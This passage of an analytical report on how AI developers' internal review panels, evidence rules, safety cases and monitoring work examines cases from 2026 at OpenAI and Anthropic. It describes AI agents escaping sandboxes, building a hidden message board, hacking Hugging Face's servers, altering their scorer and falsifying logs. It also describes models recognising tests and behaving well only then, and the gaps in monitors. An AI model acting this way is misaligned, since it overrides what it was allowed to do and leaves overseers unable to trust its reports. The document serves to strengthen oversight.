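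An AI developer probably shouldn't copy that rule. A manager who knew about it could arrange a token objection, although Dewan argues that this is harder than forcing everyone to agree. A sincere objector might also be right. The court's practice of having junior judges vote first, before they could defer to senior ones, is easier to borrow. A review panel could do the same, or collect written votes before anyone speaks.

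### Voting with the other reviewers in mind

Reviewers may not vote as the formula assumes, even if they share no blind spot. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that requiring unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals if jurors think strategically. The chance of convicting an innocent person may even rise as the jury grows.

Leaving out the blind spot, suppose one of the five reviewers runs tests that suggest a step is unsafe. Under unanimity, her objection changes the outcome only if the other four approve. But if four competent colleagues approve, she may well be wrong. If the odds were even before any tests and each colleague's vote reflects their own results, the odds are about 51 to 1 that the step is safe, even counting her result. So she approves. If her colleagues reason the same way, they all approve against their own evidence,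 and the five signatures are weak evidence that the step is safe.

Under a four-of-five rule, she has much less reason to do this. Her vote then matters only when three colleagues approve and one objects, and in that case the odds that the step is safe are about 1.4 to 1. Anyone who fears an unsafe approval much more than a delay would still object.

Laboratory evidence for the theory is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put people in groups of three or six and varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote. Under unanimity, a large share of participants voted to convict when their private information pointed to innocence, as the theory predicts. Yet the groups made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. Strategic voting is therefore a reason to discount unanimous approval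 somewhat, but not a strong reason to abandon the requirement.

### Facts that only one reviewer knows

Discussion before the vote may not solve much of this, because reviewers may fail to correct each other. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports an experiment in which groups often failed to do so.

In one experiment, university students chose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive attributes, four neutral and four negative. Candidates B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. The students read the descriptions alone and then met in groups of four to pick a winner.

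In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good points, a different two for each person. Each description also left out some of the rivals' faults. Together, the members of these groups still had all the facts, and they could have found out that A was best by telling each other what they had read. Stasser and Titus also warned the students that their colleagues might know things they didn't.

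Of the 18 groups whose members had all read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose information was divided among members. Discussion mostly strengthened the preferences people brought to the meeting, and afterwards they remembered more good things about the winner than they had before. The seven groups with divided information that chose A had all started with at least two members who favoured it.

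Stasser and Titus had expected divided groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start about B and C, but they found no sign of that. Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the failure. Group members in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* had the same goals and were paid for good choices, and they still picked the inferior option most of the time. Students choosing a fictional president differ from executives reviewing a dangerous model, but *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found the same tendency more widely. Groups often failed to share what their specialists knew and stayed with the option that most members had preferred beforehand.

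A review panel at an AI developer can easily end up in this position if each specialist knows of a different worrying result and they have all read the same reassuring summary. The study's comparison suggests that giving every reviewer all the evidence before the meeting would partly solve the problem. Where secrecy rules that out, the chair could ask each specialist what only they know before asking how they would vote.

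Adding AI systems to the panel would not obviously help. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models reproduce many of these human failures. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes one test of this, HiddenBench. Its selection criteria favour tasks that a model can usually solve with all the facts but rarely with only its own share, so a wrong group answer suggests that the models pooled their information poorly. Several copies of one model would probably share blind spots too.

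### One person to stop, several to start

A company can set different thresholds for starting a risky step and for stopping one. The argument for requiring several people to start comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think it too dangerous to publish the finding, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the most optimistic person in the group has in effect decided for everyone.

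In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each person estimates an action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If an action is harmful and each person has probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, that chance is about 16% for one person and roughly half for four. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, so hiring well-meaning people does not remove the curse. A majority vote largely removes it, because the decision then depends on the middle estimate instead of the most optimistic one.

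The first row of the table above shows the curse in a company where any of five managers can launch a step alone. Even without a blind spot, 67.2% of unsafe steps go ahead. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz called this arrangement a polyarchy and thought it more likely than a hierarchy to do well under plausible conditions. But they were considering ordinary economic projects, where failing to approve a good idea is a real loss and a bad one is usually survivable.

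Requiring a quorum to stop work, unlike requiring one to approve it, weakens oversight, especially when a fault is hard to see. Suppose each of five people independently has a 30% chance of noticing a fault. If any one of them can stop the work, it will be stopped 83% of the time. If three must agree, it will be stopped 16% of the time. One person can also act faster than a committee, which matters if a model is already running on the company's computers.

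Letting any one person block an action leads to more false stops. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the most pessimistic person then decides, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. If any of the five reviewers can block a step, they block 41% of safe steps, compared with 0.9% under majority rule. If fifty employees can each stop a safe training run, and each has a 1% chance of doing so by mistake, somebody will stop it about 39% of the time.

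A company can reject fewer safe steps by making the stop temporary. Any one reviewer could halt the work for, say, three days, after which it would resume only if a majority of reviewers agreed. The five reviewers would still delay 41% of safe steps but would finally reject only 0.9%. However, the majority could again approve unsafe steps by mistake. A pause prevents more unsafe steps than an ordinary vote only if the objector can use the time to find or explain evidence that changes colleagues' minds. A temporary stop seems worthwhile for work that is easy to restart and could do permanent damage. If it would leave expensive computers idle during a large training run, managers will want to know that people use the power sparingly, and employees may be afraid to use it at all.

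Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, since much progress began with people who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this point to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the hard case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with his clearance would presumably have voted against it. His case is a stronger objection to requiring several approvals for a warning than to requiring them for a dangerous step. A reviewer who needed three colleagues' consent before telling the board about a problem would be in Ellsberg's position.

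### Agendas, pay and dismissal

A quorum rule only applies to proposals that are put to the panel. Management usually decides when to submit a proposal, how to describe it and whether to split it into smaller steps that each look harmless. It can also resubmit a proposal that the panel has rejected. If the panel judged an unsafe step afresh each time, with a 5.8% chance of approving it, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts would be about 45%. Real reviewers would remember the earlier votes, but they would also get tired of saying no. One defence is to let reviewers put items on the agenda themselves and to fix in advance which events trigger a review.

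Reviewers who work for the same company share interests as well as evidence. They may own its stock, which could lose value if a release is delayed. They may also report to the same executive, who decides on their promotions. Such pressure can do harm even without creating a complete blind spot. If it raised each reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe step from 0.2 to 0.5, a majority of five would approve half of all unsafe steps instead of 5.8%. Requiring unanimity would reduce that to about 3%, but only if the pressure affected each reviewer independently, and a common boss tends to affect everyone together.

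The power to replace reviewers can defeat any approval threshold. Suppose a chief executive needs five approvals for an unsafe step and can replace anyone who objects. If each candidate has a 20% chance of approving, it takes five candidates on average to fill each seat with someone who approves, and about 25 to fill all five. In practice, dismissing one objector might be enough, since the others would notice that objecting can lead to dismissal.

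### Should internal reviewers have protected jobs?

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes protecting internal safety reviewers in the way that American law has protected some government agencies. The president cannot dismiss the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, without cause. They serve staggered 14-year terms, and the bank funds itself from interest on securities rather than with money from Congress. Under Caputo's proposal, an AI company's board would ratify the appointment of reviewers, restrict their removal and set aside money for their work that doesn't depend on the company's growth. The reviewers would report directly to the board.

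Caputo used OpenAI as his example. Under its rules as he described them in 2024, the chief executive controlled who sat on the Safety Advisory Group, and the board relied on that group for much of its information about risk. Leadership still appoints the group's members, so his criticism largely applies.

The proposal addresses the threat of dismissal well. A reviewer who can't be fired for an honest objection has less reason to approve against her own judgement, and the jump from 5.8% to half shows how much this protection could help. It probably matters more than requiring another signature.

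A rule against firing individual members protects a team less well against reorganisation. If OpenAI did disband its Preparedness team, as the *Financial Times* reported and OpenAI denies, such a rule would not have kept the team together. The rule would also have to protect the team's function, for example by requiring the board's consent before management closes the team, merges it or cuts its budget.

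The board may also be unable to protect anyone. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Caputo takes this as a sign that internal institutions may not be enough, and thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

Protections for reviewers also cover those who are wrong. A reviewer with both a secure job and a permanent veto could block safe work for years, so OpenAI's worry that its advisory group might "filibuster" is reasonable. Caputo accepts that his plan would add friction and leave fewer resources for useful products. He also notes that American courts have turned against independent agencies since the Supreme Court decided *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020, but that dispute is about the president's constitutional powers, and a private company can generally bind itself by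 contract. Giving reviewers fixed terms and letting them stop work only temporarily would contain much of the damage a bad reviewer could do.

Protecting reviewers from being fired would not remove their shared blind spot. All five may rely on the same faulty test, and in the illustration they would still approve at least 10% of unsafe steps.

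## What evidence should reviewers require before they approve a step?

An evidence rule sets who must prove what before reviewers approve a step, how sure the reviewers must be, which events require new evidence, and what happens when evidence is missing. Two panels with equally good members and the same facts can reach opposite decisions if their evidence rules differ.

### Proving danger and proving safety

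The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, traced the accident to a leaking joint in one booster rocket. The joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, worked poorly in the cold.

The night before Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned NASA on a conference call against launching below 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight. The air was about 36°F (2°C) when Challenger took off. The engineers had seen serious seal damage on that earlier flight, but they had no flight data from lower temperatures and couldn't show that the seals would fail. NASA managers attacked the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and the company recommended launching.

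Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, told the Commission that he and his colleagues had ended up trying, and failing, to prove that the booster would not work. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch, testified that this reversed normal practice, in which the contractor had to show that it was ready to fly. The lack of data below 53°F would normally have been a reason to wait, but it no longer prevented a launch once the engineers had to prove danger.

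*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, draws a different lesson from the accident, that the engineers could advise but had no veto. A veto for Boisjoly would probably have kept Challenger on the ground. But Thiokol as a company more or less had one, since a NASA official on the call had said he would not launch against its recommendation. Its managers gave up that power, partly because they thought they needed proof to use it and partly, in the Commission's view, to accommodate a major customer.

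The people on the call also overlooked evidence they already had. They compared only the flights with seal damage, and those had launched in both warm and cool weather. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above and on all four launched at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be well under 1%. Reviewers at an AI developer should ask for the uneventful test runs as well as the alarming ones.

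The burden of proof matters most when tests are often inconclusive. In a hypothetical example, tests of safe steps indicate safety 60% of the time and danger 2% of the time, while tests of unsafe steps indicate danger 40% of the time and safety 5% of the time. The remaining tests are inconclusive. If objectors must prove danger, 98% of safe steps and 60% of unsafe ones go ahead. If the developer must prove safety, 60% of safe steps and 5% of unsafe ones go ahead.

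If one proposal in ten is unsafe, about 14% of the unclear cases are unsafe. It is then better to block unclear cases if an unsafe step would do more than about six times as much harm as a safe one would do good. Most small experiments would fall below that threshold, so a company could let them run unless someone shows a problem. Training a model that might break into other companies' systems would very likely exceed it.

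The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about the risks. A developer that may proceed until someone proves danger gains little from a better test, and the results could count against it. If the developer must prove safety, an unclear result delays it, so it has a reason to pay for a clearer one. It also has the model, staff and computers needed for testing, which an objector usually lacks.

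### Standards, triggers and missing evidence

How sure reviewers need to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an unsafe step would do 1,000 times as much harm as a safe one does good, they should approve only when they are more than 99.9% sure that it is safe.

Testing alone rarely gives reviewers enough evidence to approve a step. After 300 independent trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and even those would prove little if real use differed from the trials. For severe risks, reviewers also need reasons to believe that the model can't cause the harm or that something would prevent it.

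Anthropic sets a qualitative standard. In its policy, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ultimately judge such arguments.

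Anthropic only recommends this standard, but it makes a firmer commitment for one case. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

A strict standard has no effect until an event triggers it. If managers choose the trigger as they go along, they can dismiss each small improvement as too minor to review. One of Anthropic's fixed triggers is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automating research. This is more precise than "a major advance", but someone still has to estimate the earlier pace and work out why it changed.

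According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's leaders later proposed industry-wide thresholds. Each time a model was about to pass a threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. Unless outsiders can verify such figures, each developer would largely decide when it has to show that its safeguards are adequate.

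Evidence rules also need a default for missing evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one for OpenAI's automated monitoring. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that the model is attacking anything. OpenAI applied similar reasoning in August 2026, when it held back its biggest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend.

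Pausing by default could backfire if pauses are expensive and staff start routinely calling alerts false to keep a run going. Someone who doesn't work on the run should therefore recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

### What a safety case contains

Safety cases are structured arguments that other safety-critical industries used before AI developers adopted them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

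Suppose a developer wants to continue a reinforcement learning run for another month. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A much simplified safety case, with invented numbers, might go like this:

1. Claim: during the next month, the model will not reach any computer outside the training cluster without staff noticing in time to stop it.
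2. Argument: this could happen only if the model got out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it works, and the monitor also missed the escape.
3. Evidence: the model tried to get out about 100 times last month. In separate tests, one attack in 1,000 got through the sandbox, and the monitor missed 2% of planted escapes. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape during the month is about 0.2%.
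4. Rebuttal: a colleague points out that the sandbox and the monitor rely on the same network log. If a model that gets out can also corrupt the log, the monitor is useless and the chance of an unnoticed escape is nearly 10%. The model will also be more capable at the end of the month than it was in the tests.

The developer might respond to the rebuttal by giving the monitor a separate log and asking for approval that expires after one week, followed by new tests.

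Without the written argument, the colleague might not have noticed that the 0.2% depended on two separate logs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists helping developers and outsiders spot shortcomings in a risk assessment as one of the main benefits of an explicit argument. A safety case also lets developers use whatever methods suit a particular system, although that makes it harder to compare one company's case with another's.

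A safety case can be clear and still fall well short of proof. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI agent that learns honesty through debate, a training method in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The case depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debating, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become significantly less honest in use, and its setting tolerates some errors. A reviewer who was 90% sure of each claim, independently of the others, would be only 66% sure that all four were true. The paper also identifies problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument could be compelling.

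### OpenAI's conditions for continuing a run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

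卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, sets out what the documentation should cover:

- Alignment training: staff and AI agents check the training data and graders for flaws that would reward the model for cheating.
- Containment: the company hardens the sandbox and the systems that host it, and keeps attacking both to find gaps.
- Monitoring: monitors reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

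According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set levels that block further progress. Developers should store transcripts of the agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter.

Someone other than the case's author then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the case, and OpenAI's performance reviews take this into account. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security hole, might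 invalidate the case.

These guidelines reverse the rule Thiokol's engineers faced, because the team that wants to continue must make the case and one unconvinced leader can stop it. The dissent report may be the most useful part, since a busy executive is more likely to find a weakness when someone has already looked for it. However, OpenAI employs the author, the dissenter and all the leaders with a veto.

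The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply when a research division wants to start using a finished model internally. OpenAI partly filled this gap in November 2026, when it reported that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions at these points, so it is unclear how often it will.

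In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz judges that OpenAI's full list would be far better than current practice. He would give the board and technical staff vetoes too, so that no single level of management holds all the veto power. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if the sandbox held. This seems right, because a failed attempt is evidence about what the model will try when the sandbox is weaker. He doubts that completing the whole list would be enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of risks, because it can leave out the one that matters.

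### A record of each decision

A safety case records why a developer thinks a step is safe, but it needn't show who doubted that or who approved the step despite those doubts. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision record with five entries, which the table fills in for the invented training run.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence | The security team, which attacked the sandbox, and the monitoring team, which planted the escapes |
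| Who challenged it, and what they said | A colleague, who objected that the sandbox and the monitor relied on the same log |
| Who decided | The head of research, by name, who approved one week instead of a month |
| Whether anyone could still stop and undo the step | Staff could halt the run and return to a saved version of the model, but could not undo an escape |
| What happened afterwards | Staff add this later |

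The developer would write all but the last entry in the record before acting. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object without suffering for it. But if an executive overrode a warning, the record would include the executive's name.

After a serious failure, a review would examine whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would pass. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging people by outcomes leads some surgeons to refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates down.

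They also warn that if a record can't change anything, "the name is decoration". Staff may also log an objection only after the decision, when it can no longer matter, so that the company appears to have listened. They suggest that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of stops.

Before Challenger flew, a Thiokol manager signed a fax that recommended the launch, acknowledged that the seals would be about 20°F colder than on the coldest earlier flight, and called the temperature data inconclusive. The fax did not mention that engineers still objected, and the Rogers Commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know this. Those officials would have learned of the objections from an entry for challenges if someone had filled it in honestly and they had read it.

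### Time to build and time to check

Good evidence takes time to gather, and a developer may finish its next model first. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each model generation. The first is the time from the start of training until the model was ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents the team had fixed beforehand.

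Suppose each generation takes four months to build and six to check, and one team does all the checking. The team finishes checking the first generation six months after the developer finishes building it. By the third generation the delay is ten months, and the developer has already finished the fifth. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved questions that pile up in this way "review debt". A second team could clear the backlog, so the delay might be as much a reason to hire more reviewers as to slow development.

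They treat the comparison between review time and training time only as a warning sign, because safety doesn't require a review to be shorter than training, and a review of any length can be good or poor. They want the decision to depend on work the developer has committed in advance to finish before the next major step, such as particular tests or the investigation of earlier incidents.

Developers could game both numbers by starting the building clock late or by defining the review so narrowly that it excludes the hard questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have an outside supervisor track the times and keep the raw logs. Until there is one, developers would track their own times and publish their definitions. This is weaker, but outsiders could at least see when a definition changed.

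### When AI systems produce the evidence

Most tests of an AI system rely on it behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a trustworthy model passes a test 98% of the time and an untrustworthy one 20% of the time. If reviewers start with odds of 9 to 1 that a model is trustworthy, a pass raises them to 44 to 1. But if the untrustworthy model recognises 80% of tests and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 84% of the time, and a pass raises the odds only to 10.5 to 1. Repeating the test adds little evidence if the model recognises it again.

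In the Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They add that AI agents now generate test data and summarise test results, so reviewers may depend on AI at several points before they see any evidence.

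Reviewers can look for evidence in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This evidence is less reliable if training rewards reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses how AI graders at OpenAI accidentally saw the chains of thought of some models in training. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the models harder to monitor. But reviewers deciding whether to approve a step could easily have relied on those chains of thought without knowing about the mistake, so they should ask how a model's training might have affected the evidence.

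An AI agent may also tamper with the evidence directly. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an agent should never write the record of its own actions. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic's policy calls for very high standards of evidence, including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence.

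### How much do people read?

People review very little of what AI agents do inside these companies. Pistillo and colleagues, citing Anthropic's reporting, say that the company's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. That is one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of that total, or one in every one to two million.

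Pistillo and colleagues' estimate for Anthropic is rough because they combine figures from separate company reports, which may not cover exactly the same activity. They estimate from OpenAI's reporting that its monitoring escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding transcripts for review. That share isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because it covers only coding work and counts escalations.

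People could not read all 50 million transcripts a week, which would take about 104,000 full-time readers at five minutes each. Reading only the flagged ones would take about 210 readers, or 2,500 if each transcript took an hour. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford to read far more than 50 transcripts, though most of the extra ones might be false alarms.

Automated systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people choose which 50 to read, so the 50 are also not a random sample. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts show serious misbehaviour. A random 50 would include at least one serious case in only about 5% of weeks, while a filter that put the serious cases first would make all 50 serious. The value of the human check therefore depends heavily on the AI filter, which may share blind spots with the model it screens.

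People could read some unflagged transcripts at random to find common failures that the monitors miss, but this is a poor way to rule out rare ones. If they read 50 a week for a year and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.12% of unflagged transcripts were bad. At Anthropic's volume, that would still allow more than 50,000 bad transcripts a week.

### What automated monitoring can still achieve

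Automated monitors can cover activity that people could never review themselves. OpenAI's monitors check the model's internal signals at every token (a small piece of text) and pass possible problems to AI investigators. According to Help Net Security, the system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Monitoring internal signals may also make it harder for a model to hide its intentions by writing harmless-looking text.

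OpenAI's process is weaker on speed. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they haven't cleared the alert within another 30 minutes. A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for about an hour, even though OpenAI can cut off its output within seconds of an order. For the most serious alerts, it would be safer to pause first and investigate afterwards.

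OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the misses to be low in severity. This is useful evidence that monitoring can improve after an incident. But OpenAI chose tasks where it already knew of misbehaviour and graded the misses itself, so the test can't show how well the system handles unfamiliar behaviour.

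Before relying on a monitor, reviewers could ask people who didn't build it to plant new kinds of misbehaviour and count how many cases it catches. If it caught all 300 planted cases, reviewers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of cases like those. They would still have to judge whether the planted cases resemble what a model would do to evade the monitor.

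## What has internal review caught, and what has it missed?

In 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic found risks that led both companies to stop some of their work. Both companies also learned late that AI agents being tested had broken into other organisations' systems, and most of the stoppages came after those break-ins.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's live systems, apparently to do better on their test. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The model behind most of the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a pre-release review would not have examined it.

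OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first signs to training runs in May. Some agents had tasks they couldn't complete offline. They looked for ways onto the internet and began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May some agents had got online. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

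The board was still running on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation and saw that they were using the board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. They may have thought suspicious activity was normal in a test that asks agents to hack.

A week later the agents' activity knocked the software store offline. On 5 July responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it, so they shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. Yet the leaders of incident response still didn't recognise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents that had trained while the first board was running built a new one and got back online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private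 code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and by 20 July they had evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI deserves some credit for making the connection within a day of the last alert. But that alert concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had already found an OpenAI address in their evidence, so they might have identified the source themselves if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone.

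OpenAI took about eight weeks to get from the internal team's first observation to an understanding of what was going on. Staff saw part of it in May, in June and again in early July, so detection wasn't the main problem. They misjudged how serious it was, and what one group knew didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. Requiring more signatures would have done little about this, because nobody had given the full information to the people who would sign.

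OpenAI had also decided in advance to concentrate its monitoring of models' written reasoning on frontier training runs and internal deployments, which it considered riskiest. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that no such monitoring was running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This approach is circular, because a model that staff underestimate gets less of the scrutiny that would correct their estimate. When OpenAI later ran the review system from its commercial products on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

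Staff were also short of time. Shepparton News, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that employees struggled to keep up with the data.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It found and shut down another version from the same model family on 29 July, which suggests it lacked a complete list of what it was running.

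In August the company extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams together, so one team is less likely to keep a warning to itself. The new 30-minute rule for these alerts would probably have required the responders on 27 June to stop the evaluation, because the alert was real.

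OpenAI announced in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026) that its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the incident and received regular briefings on the new controls. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The public account of those signals comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked its outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June.

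### Anthropic's search of its own tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It reported in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, as The Next Web notes. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April.

Anthropic already had the transcripts, found the breaches once it looked for them, and published what it found. But its ordinary checks had missed the breaches for up to three months, and it began looking only after a competitor's failure had become public.

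Such breaches are hard to find by chance. If each of three breaches appeared in a single transcript, one transcript in 47,000 would contain a breach. Someone who read 50 random transcripts a week would take about 18 years on average to find one. A targeted search is far more practical, but someone has to suspect a problem first.

### Pauses after an incident

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to attack its own research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI did not name the executive who made these decisions.

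OpenAI gave two reasons for pausing training: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its safety framework also committed it to pause development at the Critical threshold. Still, the incident seems to have been enough to stop some of the work, because OpenAI halted many research runs involving tools immediately after it, more than two weeks before tests of Astra raised concerns.

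Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments, for several weeks according to its 31 August account. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. It paused after its own models' break-ins, which it had looked for only after break-ins by OpenAI's models.

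OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to 20 September. That was only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter controls, so those controls evidently had gaps. But the company responded much faster than in the summer. It seems to have paused on the day it found the problem, before any outside organisation reported harm.

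The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a fairly low standard, since it allows for routes that take more effort. OpenAI itself decided that the standard was sufficient to restart training.

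### Problems found before an incident

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal test results. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

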